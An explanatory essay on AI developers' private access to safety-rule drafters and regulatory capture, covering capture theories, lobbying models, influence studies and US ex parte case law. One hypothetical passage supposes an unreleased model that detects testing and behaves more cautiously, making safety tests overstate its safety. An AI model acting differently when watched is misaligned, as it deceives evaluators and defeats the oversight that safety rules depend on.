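# AI developers' private access to rule drafters and the risk of regulatory capture

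## What counts as privileged access, and when is it capture?

Developers, the companies that build advanced AI models, often meet privately with the people who draft AI safety rules. Suppose an official has to decide which safety tests a developer must run before it releases a new model. Developers wrote many of the existing tests and know what each one costs and which ones their own models tend to fail, so the official calls two developers to ask which tests to require.

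Critics of private conversations between AI developers and rule drafters worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry shifts a rule away from the public interest and towards its own. But officials can hardly write technical rules without talking to technical people. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an interview study of US AI policy, calls some industry participation inevitable and even desirable, because it gives regulators expertise they lack. Whether a conversation leads to capture depends on how the resulting rule differs from what the official would have written without it, and which version serves the public better.

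### Who drafts the rules

A drafter is anyone who writes the text of a rule. AI safety rules take five main forms, each with its own kind of drafter.

| Form | Who drafts it | When outsiders can reach the drafter |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Legislators, their aides and committee staff; in the EU, the European Commission writes the first proposal | Before the bill appears, at hearings, and while members negotiate amendments |
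| Agency regulation | Agency staff | Before the agency publishes a proposal, during the comment period and, for major US rules, during White House review |
| Code of practice | Experts whom a public body appoints, or the industry itself | In working groups, in written feedback on drafts, and in separate meetings |
| Technical standard | Members of a standards committee, often including company employees | By joining the committee, or by commenting when it circulates a draft |
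| Voluntary agreement | Officials and the companies that will sign | During the negotiation, which outsiders rarely attend |

Statutes tend to state duties broadly and leave the detail to other bodies. In the United States, that body is usually an agency. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agency publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments and must consider them before it issues the final rule, a procedure known as notice and comment. The EU's AI Act leaves much of its detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one of these standards is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duty. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) describes the Act as relying heavily on these standards and on companies' self-assessments. Developers of general-purpose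 AI can also show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025.

Notice and comment creates a public record, but agency staff have already written a full proposal by the time it starts. Anyone who spoke to them earlier did so before the public had anything to comment on. On standards committees, a developer's employee may be writing the rules, so developers aren't clearly outsiders to the drafting. A voluntary agreement needs the developer's signature, which gives the developer something close to a veto over each sentence.

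Access can also be lopsided in public hearings. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examined a US Senate subcommittee's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry.

### Contact, access, influence and capture

Contact is any exchange about a rule between a drafter and an interested party. Anyone can make contact by sending an email. Access starts when the drafter agrees to a meeting, reads suggested wording, or offers a seat on a working group. Access is privileged when some interested parties get it and others do not. It need not be secret, and groups other than companies can have it. For example, a safety charity has privileged access if it briefs a senator's aide while a start-up cannot get a reply.

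Influence is the difference that a contact makes to the text. The political scientist David Truman argued in 1951, in a passage quoted in *Access to Politics*, that no interest group can reach power without access to some point of decision in government. Access is therefore necessary on his account, but how often it is enough remains open. *Does Access Lead to Influence?* reports that researchers on EU lobbying treat access and influence as closely related but empirically separate, and it raises the possibility that the link between them is spurious. For example, a drafter who already agrees with a developer may take its calls and write a rule it likes, even if the calls had no effect on the text.

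Yackee's *Reconsidering Agency Capture During Regulatory Policymaking* (2013) defines capture as control of an agency's decisions by a group outside the agency, and treats influence as necessary for capture but not sufficient. Most other definitions, including the ones below, add harm to the public. If a developer shows an official that a proposed test gives a different answer every time someone runs it, and she deletes the test, the developer has influenced the rule and probably improved it. If the test works but the developer's model fails it, and the developer persuades her to delete it, the rule ends up with the same text, but only this second case could be capture.

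### From Stigler to degrees of capture

Modern arguments about regulatory capture go back to the economist George Stigler. His *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argued that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, by Carrigan and Coglianese, points out that his article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". Stigler reasoned that the state has a power to coerce that companies lack. An industry could ask the state for cash, but every new firm in the trade would then claim a share, so it does better to ask the state to keep new firms out. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then controlled entry to the US airline business and had not allowed one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. On his account, voters tolerate such favours because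 voting on each one would be far too burdensome, so they leave the matter to representatives with wide discretion.

Stigler's most detailed case was the weight limit on trucks. By the early 1930s trucks were taking freight from the railroads, and every state regulated their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and therefore competed with the train. In a statistical comparison of the states, Stigler found that limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where rail hauls were longer (trucks competed poorly over long distances), and where more of the roads had a good surface. These three variables accounted for half of the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

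The pattern fits the railroads' interests, but outside a few states such as Texas, it provides little evidence of what the railroads actually did. Stigler accepted this, and later wrote that one should deduce a policy's intended effects from its actual ones. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this standard of proof is far too low. They cite the economist Roger Noll, who observed that every regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners is almost certain to find them.

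Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. In weak capture, special interests reduce the net benefit of a rule, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. In strong capture, the public would be better off scrapping the rule, or replacing both the rule and the agency. As a hypothetical example, a testing rule as first drafted would prevent harm worth 100 at a cost of 40, for a net gain of 60. After lobbying, it prevents harm worth 50 at a cost of 30. This is weak capture, because the public has lost two thirds of the gain but should still keep the rule. If the lobbied version prevented harm worth only 20 at the same cost of 30, the capture would be strong.

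On this definition, the labels measure damage to the public, regardless of who was in charge. Carpenter and Moss accept that a rule could serve the industry's purposes entirely and still count as weakly captured. Carpenter's essay for ProMarket uses "strong" differently, for cases in which the industry in effect writes and carries out the policy. An AI standard written largely by developers' employees could therefore be strongly captured in the essay's sense but only weakly captured in the book's, or not captured at all if it is a good standard.

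### Carpenter's test

Several generations of scholars have shown that agency decisions correlate with what industries want, but Carpenter (2013) complains in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that few of them have shown that capture caused the correlation. He and Moss propose a three-step test, and a claim of capture has to pass every step.

A finding of capture starts with a stated account of the public interest, specific enough that someone could show it to be wrong. This is difficult for AI because experts differ on what regulation should achieve. In 17 expert interviews, Wei and colleagues collected 14 different goals for regulating general-purpose AI. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Carpenter's essay suggests getting around such disagreement by asking whether a rule departs from the purpose of its statute. That works tolerably well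 for an agency regulation or a standard written under a statute, but not for the statute itself or a voluntary agreement with no statute behind it. Posner's *The Concept of Regulatory Capture* (2014) limits the term to firms that subvert their regulator, and excludes laws that the legislature meant to favour those firms. Carpenter and Moss count legislative capture too. A weak AI law that a developer persuaded a legislature to pass for the developer's benefit could therefore count as capture under their definition but not under Posner's.

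Researchers then need evidence that the rule moved away from that public interest and towards the industry's, which requires a starting point for comparison. They can compare successive drafts if the drafters publish them. But if a drafter talked to developers before writing anything, no draft predates that contact, and researchers have to argue about what the drafter would otherwise have written.

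The last step is to show that the industry acted with intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Showing a motive is not enough. For the deleted test, the evidence might be a message from the developer asking for the deletion, some sign that it knew the test protected the public, and a reason to think the official would otherwise have kept it.

A rule that matches an industry's wishes is therefore not enough to prove capture. The official's own engineers may have disliked the test before any developer contacted them. The public and the developers may both want a test that gives consistent results. Officials also make mistakes, and agencies drift from their mandates. Carpenter and Moss apply this standard of proof even to the best-known American case, Stigler's example of the Civil Aeronautics Board. They write that it comes closer than any other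 case to meeting the standard, but that proof that the airlines' own actions caused the policy is still elusive.

A standard that high will miss some real cases, as Carpenter and Moss acknowledge, but they think false alarms are currently the more common error. The requirement of intent is the hardest part to defend. Officials who spend years among company staff can come to see problems as the companies do without noticing it, and there may be no document showing that anyone sought this. Private conversations also leave few records, so a failure to prove capture is weak evidence that it didn't happen. Wei and colleagues don't require intent. They define capture as an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms. Even under this less demanding definition, most of the people they interviewed in early 2024 did not think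 US policy on general-purpose AI was captured, though many disliked how much influence the industry had.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, coded 100 news articles and found 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms, such as lobbying, private meetings with regulators and contentious readings of existing law. They state that the study does not try to measure the extent of capture. In Carpenter's terms, the count is evidence about whether the industry acted, but it does not establish what the public interest was or that the rule shifted.

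People also use the word "capture" for political ends. In *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, Yackee (2022) examined 41 US Food and Drug Administration regulations and guidance documents and argues that those who lose a policy fight apply the label differently from those who win. Coglianese writes in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* that what people see as capture depends on their definitions, their values and their assumptions about what would have happened otherwise.

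### Stricter rules and weaker ones

Capture can weaken a rule or produce a strict one that burdens a firm's competitors. Most people picture the first kind, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Firms get duties removed, or get officials to enforce them weakly. Stigler mostly had the second kind in mind, as with the strict Texas truck limit, which the railroads liked because it fell on their competitors.

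A rule can have the same effect without naming a rival if it imposes fixed costs. If mandatory safety tests cost $5 million per model, testing one model takes 0.1% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $5 billion and 50% for a start-up with revenue of $10 million. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports that the economist Sam Peltzman sees this effect in drug approval, where large established firms bear the cost of proving that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small innovators do, and in the US banking reforms of 2010, which led many smaller banks to leave the business. Peltzman allows that such rules may do good on balance. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, is more pessimistic about technology law, and expects the largest companies to shape the rules that should constrain them and to end up better protected from competition.

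The standard of proof for capture remains the same. Carpenter and Moss criticise economists who found that workplace and environmental rules fell harder on small firms and concluded from this that large firms had used the rules against them. If the biggest developers support an expensive AI testing duty, they might be trying to shut out rivals, or the duty might be sensible despite its cost.

The evidence suggests that capture in AI is more likely to weaken rules than to tighten them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator on other grounds, concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules that would keep competitors out. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. They pointed to industry efforts to raise the computing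 threshold at which the EU's AI Act treats a model as advanced, which would have left fewer models subject to the stricter duties. One expert described a change that would loosen rules for some companies and tighten them for others, by moving requirements from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that deploy them.

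## Why would a private meeting change a safety rule?

A developer that dislikes a proposed safety test can publish its objections. If a private meeting changes the rule more than a published letter would, the drafter must be getting something from the meeting that she would not get from the letter. It could be a fact, a political warning, free work or a threat, and regular contact may also change how she sees the subject. One meeting can involve several of these, but each explanation leads to different predictions about which rules will change and which drafters developers will spend time on.

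### Facts that only the developer has

The simplest explanation is that the developer knows something the drafter needs to know. Suppose a developer has trained a new model but not released it. Its engineers discover that the model can often detect when it is being tested and then behaves more cautiously, so a standard safety test makes it look safer than it is. An official writing a testing rule cannot find this out herself, because neither she nor any outside researcher can run the model, and published studies cover only older models. If the developer doesn't tell her, she may write the rule around a test that doesn't work.

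According to legal scholarship that Dickinson cites, agencies turn to the regulated industry for guidance partly because they lack expertise and resources. Several experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that AI companies exploit this gap, usually by withholding information. One pointed out that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4, its 2023 model, than about its earlier models, at a time when the industry still normally released such information. Companies can also share information selectively. A former congressional staffer recalled a hearing at which witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange mixed helpful information with points that suited the company.

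If private meetings change rules by giving drafters facts, developers should have the most influence over questions that nobody else can investigate, and should lose it once outsiders can run the model themselves. This explanation would fail for a rule that changed after a meeting in which the developer only repeated what it had already published. Privacy matters because a developer may describe an unreleased model's failures only where rivals and attackers won't hear, but that also excludes anyone who could correct the developer.

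### When listening makes the rule worse

In an invented example, requiring a safety test would prevent harm worth 90 and cost either 40 or 120, with equal odds. Only the developer knows which. If the drafter also knew the cost, it would require the test at 40, for a net gain of 50, and drop it at 120, to avoid a net loss of 30. The developer doesn't want the test, so it always says the cost is 120.

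A drafter who hears from nobody uses the average cost of 80 and requires the test, which is a mistake only when the true cost is 120. If she meets the developer privately and believes its claim, she always drops the test, which is a mistake when the true cost is 40. Now suppose the developer has to make its claim in public, where outsiders rebut it 60% of the time when it is false and never when it is true. The drafter then requires the test only if someone rebuts the claim. The table shows her losses compared with knowing the true cost.

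| What the drafter hears | Loss if the test costs 40 | Loss if the test costs 120 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| A private claim, which she believes | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| A public claim, when outsiders rebut 60% of false ones | 40% of 50 = 20 | 0 | 10 |

So the private meeting makes the rule worse than hearing nobody would, and the public claim makes it better. If outsiders rebut a share *r* of false claims and the drafter accepts every claim that goes unanswered, the average loss is ½ × (1 − *r*) × 50, or 25 × (1 − *r*). This equals 15, the loss from hearing nobody, when *r* is 40%, so the drafter gains from hearing the developer in public only if outsiders rebut more than 40% of false claims.

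Honesty can have the same effect as rebuttal. If the developer admits to a low cost in some share of private meetings, the same formula applies, and the meetings improve the rule once that share passes 40%. A developer that always told the truth would reduce the loss to zero. Access can therefore improve or worsen a rule, even when the drafter is entirely well-meaning.

The damage also depends on how much the drafter trusts the developer. If she knew that the developer would say 120 whether or not it was true, she would learn nothing from the meeting, require the test anyway and lose only 15. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, give a reason for some trust: attempts to deceive legislators are uncommon, because lying can ruin a lobbyist who has to deal with the same people again. But that penalty only deters lying if someone finds out. Unless someone outside the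 company can examine an unreleased model, the rebuttal rate for a claim about it may be close to zero, even if the developer makes the claim in public.

### Warnings about who will object

A drafter may also want to know whether her rule can survive. Suppose an aide's bill makes developers wait 90 days between testing a model and releasing it. A developer's lobbyist tells her that three senators on the committee will vote against 90 days but would accept 30, so she changes the number, though she has learned nothing about safety. Hall and Deardorff call such vote estimates political intelligence, a term they also use for advice on procedure and predictions of how other people will react. A lobbyist might similarly warn an agency that a company will sue.

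Some of this information comes out only in private. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that publicly support regulation of general-purpose AI are much less supportive privately, so a drafter who read only their public statements would underestimate the opposition. A drafter might also overestimate it, because a trade association's warning that "the industry" will fight a clause might reflect the views of a few members. One expert at a technical research organisation told Wei and colleagues that the impression of an industry consensus was by far the biggest channel of influence, and others said that the largest companies may have more control over what trade associations decide.

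If a drafter makes concessions to keep a rule from being blocked, we would expect her to make them to people who can block it, when a vote or lawsuit is near. With a safe majority, she should have no reason to concede. If she gives the same concession to a developer with no allies and no grounds to sue, fear of losing the rule doesn't explain it. Concessions made to save a rule could help or harm the public. Cutting a required wait from 90 days to 30 weakens the rule, but it still protects people better than no rule if the 90-day version would have failed.

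### Free work

Hall and Deardorff's main argument starts from a puzzle about lobbying in the US Congress. Studies going back to 1963 found that lobbyists spend most of their effort on members who already agree with them, yet lobbyists trying to change minds should concentrate on undecided members. Hall and Deardorff also doubt that lobbyists buy votes, because the estimated price seems too low. One careful study of campaign money estimated that farm groups won votes by giving only about $180 more during the debate on the 1985 farm bill, and $130 more in 1990.

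"Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy" (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) proposes that lobbying is mostly a subsidy. A legislator cares about many issues and has too little staff time for any of them, while a lobbyist specialises in a few. The lobbyist supplies research, political intelligence and labour to a legislator who already wants the same thing, which helps the legislator get more done. In economic terms, lobbying relaxes the legislator's budget constraint without changing her preferences.

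The kind of help a developer offers affects how an aide divides her time. Suppose she spends five hours a week on AI and fifteen on other subjects. If the developer writes a speech she was going to write anyway, that saves her four hours, and she may well spend three of them on the other subjects. If the developer's lawyer instead offers to work on an AI amendment for as long as she does, each hour she puts into it produces twice as much, so she has a reason to take hours away from the other subjects. Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying resembles this second arrangement, a matching grant, because a lobbyist cannot introduce an amendment and has to work through someone who can.

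Hall and Deardorff predict that lobbyists will help their strongest allies most, favour powerful allies such as committee leaders, seldom lobby the undecided and leave opponents alone. The allies should then work harder on the issue without changing their views. Evidence that developers spend most of their time on sceptical or undecided drafters, or that allies accept the help but work no harder, would count against the theory. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change minds, but they think the conditions for it are relatively uncommon.

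A private meeting can change a rule without changing anyone's mind. An aide may already agree with a developer but lack the time to write an amendment. If the developer's lawyer writes it with her, the developer has influenced the text even though she agreed from the start.

Safety groups can provide the same service. Hall and Deardorff note that public-interest groups with no campaign money and few members to mobilise still get access, because legislators can use their research. The balance between safety groups and companies then depends on which side can offer more free labour. Wei and colleagues cite an analysis that found industry organisations had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. Companies also pay for some technical staff inside government. The former congressional staffer thought that more technical expertise in an office made the most extreme forms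 of regulation less likely.

The theory is about legislators, who can choose their issues. Agency staff mostly have to write the rules a statute assigns to them, but they are also short of time. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) suggests that even officials who joined an agency because they believed in its mission may be relieved when industry writes a regulation, since the final rule arrives sooner.

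### More information than anyone can read

Wagner's own theory is about too much information rather than too little. In information capture, an industry gains control over a rule through the volume or complexity of the information it supplies. Agency staff receive letters, calls, memos, formal comments and petitions during the years it takes to write a rule, and US law requires them to consider all of it. Agencies have no limits on the length of submissions, as appeal courts do for legal briefs, and a company that sends 2,000 pages pays nothing towards the cost of reading them.

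The greater effect may be on everyone else, because taking part costs more as the material grows longer and more technical. A public-interest group also finds it harder to explain to its donors why an obscure clause matters, so it may give up halfway through. The agency then has only one side's evidence and threats to sue. Wagner doesn't expect officials to give way on every point, but thinks the pressure probably affects some of the choices in the final rule.

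Wagner argues that information capture can succeed against staff who are determined to resist it, and that it can happen even if the industry isn't trying to manipulate anyone. It should be worst where the subject is technical and the industry's opponents are poorly funded, as in much of AI safety. The theory would be in doubt if small groups kept up with a long, technical process to the end, or if the rule became no more favourable to the industry after they left.

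A single private meeting is a poor example of the problem. Wagner notes that people tend to keep to the point in a meeting or phone call because time is short, and that excess information builds up over the whole life of a rule. A developer that meets the drafters every month and sends a technical memo after each meeting would fit the theory much better.

The evidence from AI so far gives limited support to Wagner's theory of information capture. Tran and colleagues analysed 2,664 comments on 40 US federal requests for views about AI. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses cited less evidence than others, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and more law. They found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. However, comparing comments of equal length removes the effect of volume, which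 is half of Wagner's theory. The study also left out reports attached to the comments, and written comments do not include what developers told officials in meetings.

### A shared outlook

Contact can also slowly change what a drafter regards as normal. Engstrom (2013) contrasts older theories of capture, which rest on material interests, with newer ones of "cognitive" or "cultural" capture, in which regulators come to think like the industry. Following the legal scholar James Kwak's 2013 work on cultural capture in finance, Wei and colleagues divide it into three routes: officials identify with the industry as a group, share social networks with its staff, or defer to its people because of their status.

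Status seems to matter most in AI, and experts in seven interviews raised it. Some company executives dismiss outside experts as out of date and say that anyone who really builds these systems would not be afraid of them. One interviewee said that elected officials enjoy being close to a "cool tech CEO". But no interviewee suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak described in finance.

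If a drafter wrote a rule because she had come to share developers' outlook, she should also lean towards the industry on questions that no developer has raised with her, and keep doing so after the meetings stop. A single meeting with a developer she does not know should make little difference. This explanation would look weak if officials with many industry contacts wrote much the same rules as colleagues with none, or if they already held their views before meeting anyone from the industry. Even if the drafter did come to agree with developers, it may be because they were right.

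US senators could absorb the industry's assumptions without private access, because technology executives testified at public Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024.

### The power to walk away

A drafter who rejects everything a developer says may still have to give way if the rule needs the developer's cooperation. This is clearest for voluntary agreements and codes. Suppose a strict code would prevent 30 units of harm at each developer that signs it, but only two of five would sign, for a total of 60. A weaker code would prevent only 15 units at each, but all five would sign, for a total of 75. The drafters serve the public better by weakening the code, provided the other three really would refuse the strict one. If they were bluffing, all five would have signed the strict code, and it would have prevented 150 units of harm.

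Developers have less leverage over binding rules, but they still have some. Birhane and colleagues list economic coercion of governments as one way capture happens, and they cite research on AI companies that put pressure on regulators by withholding their services from a jurisdiction. Wei and colleagues left private threats out of their discussion because they considered such threats less relevant in the United States.

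Threats are hard for outsiders to identify. When the French developer Mistral formed a partnership with Helsing, a German defence start-up, a news report described it as an attempt to build closer ties with the German government. Two people coded the article for Birhane and colleagues, and only one labelled this economic coercion. The team then restricted the category to explicit threats and dropped the label. A developer has reason to avoid making explicit threats in public, and may speak more plainly in a private meeting.

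If developers get their influence from being able to refuse to sign, voluntary codes should contain more concessions than binding rules on the same subject, and the largest concessions should go to the developers whose refusal would do the most damage. If developers threatened to stay out, won no concessions and signed anyway, that would suggest their threats have little influence.

### Two maps of influence on AI policy

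Two studies have tried to list the channels through which industry influences AI policy. Wei and colleagues interviewed experts in January and February 2024, when no government in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI. They chose interviews because most information about industry influence is not public. In each of the 17 interviews, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes, they showed the expert a table of possible channels and asked which mattered most in AI policy at the time. Two researchers then coded the transcripts independently.

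| Channel | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Information management, such as withholding data | 9 |
| Status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
| Information overload | 1 |

Agenda-setting means steering officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others. As examples, experts mentioned companies that warn of an AI race with China and companies whose published safety policies become the starting point for regulation. An academic who studies AI ethics said that attention to text and image generation leads people to ignore uses such as surveillance. A developer can do much of this in speeches and reports, without a private meeting.

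The counts show what experts thought was important, which may differ from what had the most effect. The sample was not random, and the researchers approached nobody who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewees included one current and one former congressional staffer, but nobody whom the study describes as agency staff. The low count for information overload is therefore weaker evidence that overload is unimportant, because the people most likely to receive too many documents were not interviewed.

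Birhane and colleagues drew up a list of 27 mechanisms and looked for them in two sets of news articles. The first set was 25 articles drawn at random from 100 that a group of researchers had collected on AI regulation and capture. The second was 75 Reuters articles from periods around three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. Two team members read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the combined 100 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44 and on none for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and kept only the mechanisms that both accepted.

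The results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' collection but in only 3% of the Reuters articles. The figures for officials who moved between government and industry were 24% and 5%. These numbers reflect what journalists report and what researchers save, and neither group can see most private meetings. Some categories also assume that capture occurred. The list counts a government that adopts the industry's framing as a mechanism of capture, but the government may have held that view already.

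Neither study compares successive drafts of a rule. Birhane and colleagues say their results don't show whether regulatory outcomes were affected. To find such an effect, a researcher would need the rule's wording before and after a dated meeting, and a comparison, such as a similar clause that no developer had raised. Suppose an official decides on Monday to delete a test, meets a developer on Tuesday, and deletes the test on Wednesday. An interviewee could describe the meeting accurately, and a coder could label a news report about it correctly, without either of them knowing that the official had made the decision before the meeting.

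## What must officials disclose about private contacts?

Outsiders can't find out whether a private meeting changed a rule unless they know the meeting took place. In the United States, disclosure depends mostly on when the meeting happened. An agency drafting an AI safety rule can meet a developer twenty times before it publishes a proposal, and no general law requires it to disclose those meetings. After publication, it should put a summary of each later meeting in the docket, the public file for the rule, though this expectation comes more from agencies' own policies than from any statute.

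### Why the law treats trials and rules differently

Lawyers call a private contact between a decision-maker and one side an ex parte communication, a term borrowed from the courts. If a judge discusses a lawsuit privately with one side's lawyer, the other side has no chance to respond. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), the basic law on how US agencies make decisions, restricts such contacts in some agency proceedings. When an agency must decide only on the record of a trial-like hearing, 5 U.S.C. 557(d) bans contacts about the merits between interested outsiders and any official likely to take part in the decision.

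Agencies write most of their rules through notice and comment instead, under section 553, which contains no such ban. The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railroads, noted in the Federal Register (2017) that Congress had declined requests to extend the ban to these rules.

In 1977 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, adopted Recommendation 77-3, *Ex parte Communications in Informal Rulemaking Proceedings*, which defends treating rulemaking differently from lawsuits. A lawsuit has a few named parties, but a general rule may interest thousands of people, and useful information can come from sources that nobody could list in advance. To guarantee everyone a chance to reply, an agency would have to name them all as parties and hear every argument in their presence, which ACUS thought neither practicable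 nor desirable. A complete ban on private contacts would also stop an official writing an AI testing rule from phoning university researchers as well as developers.

### The court cases, 1959 to 1981

The first important case arose when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) moved television Channel 2 from Springfield, Illinois, to St. Louis and Terre Haute, and gave Springfield two other channels. Sangamon Valley Television, which had applied for Channel 2 in Springfield, sued. According to Casebriefs' *Sangamon Valley Television Corp. v. United States*, the president of a rival company, Signal Hill, had repeatedly discussed the move with FCC commissioners while they were considering it. He took them to lunch and bought them turkeys for Thanksgiving. Seven weeks after the deadline for comments, he sent each commissioner a letter that never reached the public file.

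The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, did not know about these private contacts when it first upheld the decision. Witnesses described them to a House subcommittee in 1958, and the government then told the Supreme Court. In its brief, quoted in Go Syfert's *Sangamon Valley Television Corp. v. United States*, the government added that Sangamon's representatives had also lobbied commissioners privately. The Supreme Court sent the case back, and in 1959 the D.C. Circuit ordered the FCC to reopen the proceeding.

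The court gave two reasons. First, the FCC had broken its own rule against late comments. Second, the case involved "conflicting private claims to a valuable privilege", the television channel, and basic fairness required the Commission to settle such claims in the open. The FCC had used the procedure for making ordinary rules, but it was choosing between rivals, as a court would.

*Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977) concerned FCC rules that restricted the films and sports cable companies could show on pay channels. Broadcasters, cable companies and film studios sought out commissioners and their staff to discuss the rules in private, often after the public argument had closed. By the court's count, in that late period cable interests had about nine meetings with Commission staff, film and sports interests had five each, and public-interest groups had none (quoted in Murphy, *Enhancing the Role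 of Public Interest Organizations in Rulemaking via Pre-Notice Transparency*, 2012).

The D.C. Circuit suspected that the final rules were a compromise among industries, when the commissioners should have used their own judgement of the public interest. It also said judges could not properly review a decision if the Commission kept one record for the public and another for insiders. Nobody outside the meetings could challenge what the companies had said in them.

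Under the court's opinion in *Home Box Office Inc v. Federal Communications Commission* (OpenJurist), an agency generally need not put private contacts in a public file if they occur before it publishes a proposed rule, but it must disclose any information from them that becomes the basis for its action. After publication, officials involved in the decision should refuse to discuss the rule with interested private parties. If a contact happens anyway, the agency must immediately put the document, or a summary of the conversation, in the public file so that others can respond.

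The judges doubted that a new decision would fix the problem, because the commissioners could not forget what they had heard. They ordered a hearing to establish who had said what and gave the Commission 120 days to report.

Judge MacKinnon agreed with the result but thought the court's rule was far too broad. He would have applied it only where companies compete for a valuable privilege, or where a rule treats competing businesses selectively and large sums are at stake. Most AI safety rules would probably fall outside even the second category. If an agency had to choose which of two developers got the only licence to sell a medical model, the case would resemble the fight over Channel 2. A rule requiring every developer to test its models would not raise the same problem, even if one developer could comply more cheaply. A computing threshold that covered one developer's largest model and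 narrowly excluded its rival's is harder to classify, because it would not award a licence but MacKinnon might have called it selective treatment.

The D.C. Circuit narrowed its position the same year in *Action for Children's Television v. FCC* (1977). An advocacy group had challenged the Commission's decision not to issue proposed rules and complained of private discussions. The court upheld the decision. The public had had a meaningful opportunity to take part, and *Ex Parte Communications in Informal Rulemaking* (Sferra-Bonistalli, 2013) notes that the court found private groups were not competing for a specific privilege. The court therefore saw no serious question of fairness.

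The Supreme Court undermined *Home Box Office* in 1978 with *Vermont Yankee*, a nuclear power case that did not discuss private contacts. The justices held that agencies may add procedures beyond those Congress requires, but that courts generally may not impose them. They left room for exceptions in "extremely rare" circumstances. Since section 553 does not ban private contacts, the ban in *Home Box Office* looked like an extra procedure that courts could no longer demand. Murphy found in 2012 that no court had formally overruled *Home Box Office*, but that its approach had not lasted long.

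*Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981) is still the leading decision. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had set emission limits for coal-fired power plants. The Environmental Defense Fund complained that coal interests had mounted an "ex parte blitz" after the comment period closed, and that the agency had then weakened the limits. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to put documents of "central relevance" in the docket but did not forbid private contacts. The EPA had docketed most of them early enough to give the public an effective chance to respond. Due process did not require a ban either, because the companies were not competing for a valuable privilege. The court also accepted that an agency need not docket every conversation.

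The judges admitted that private contacts could create a secret record, but they thought unelected officials owe much of their legitimacy to being open to the people their rules affect. They also reasoned that the EPA's duty to justify the final limits in public left less room for politics to distort a technical decision. Murphy accepts that a public justification will not explain everything. He notes that the EPA would be unlikely to announce that it had softened some limits because a senator came from West Virginia, which has a lot of coal.

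After *Sierra Club*, a private meeting alone is unlikely to get an ordinary rule struck down, but relying on undisclosed evidence might. Carol Ann Siciliano, an EPA official, wrote in comments on an ACUS draft that if her agency relied on non-public information and did not disclose it to the court, judges would probably strike the rule down. She made an exception for confidential business information. Her comments were published as Siciliano and Bremer (2014), *Ex Parte Communications in Informal Rulemaking*.

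This protects the public better against some kinds of influence than others. Suppose a developer privately shares test results with an official, and she drops a proposed test because of them. She has to reveal the results in some form, or the rule may not survive a lawsuit. Now suppose the developer instead tells her that three senators are angry about the test. She can drop it and justify the decision with evidence already in the docket, such as a published study of the test's cost. A judge may find that justification adequate and would have no reason to ask about the senators.

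### What ACUS recommends at each stage

In 1977, ACUS identified three concerns about private communications: they conflict with the public's demand for open government, courts may lack significant information, and other people may be unable to reply. It thought public files and summaries of conversations could ease the first two, but saw no simple solution to the third. In Recommendation 2014-4, ACUS also raised the problem of unequal access, which gets worse when officials lack the time to meet everyone who asks. The recommendation covers communications about a rule's substance, but not questions about its timetable or the agency's procedures.

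Suppose a developer meets agency staff in March, and the agency publishes a proposed AI testing rule on June 1 and takes comments until July 31. ACUS recommends no restriction on the March meeting. The agency may mention it when it publishes the proposal, file a note in the docket later, or not disclose it at all.

If the developer returns on July 1, the agency should disclose the date, the place and the people involved, and file a written summary of what they said, along with any documents the developer handed over. The developer may write the summary, but the agency is responsible for making sure it is adequate. If staff cannot see everyone who wants a meeting, they should consider holding a public one.

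By September 1 the comment period is over, and other people may have no chance to answer what the developer says. ACUS lets agencies decide whether to allow meetings this late. If a meeting produces significant new information that officials choose to consider, they should disclose it and consider reopening the comments. ACUS warns that reopening them can delay a rule significantly. An official who learns in September that a required test gives unreliable results might therefore have to choose between delaying the rule and issuing a worse one.

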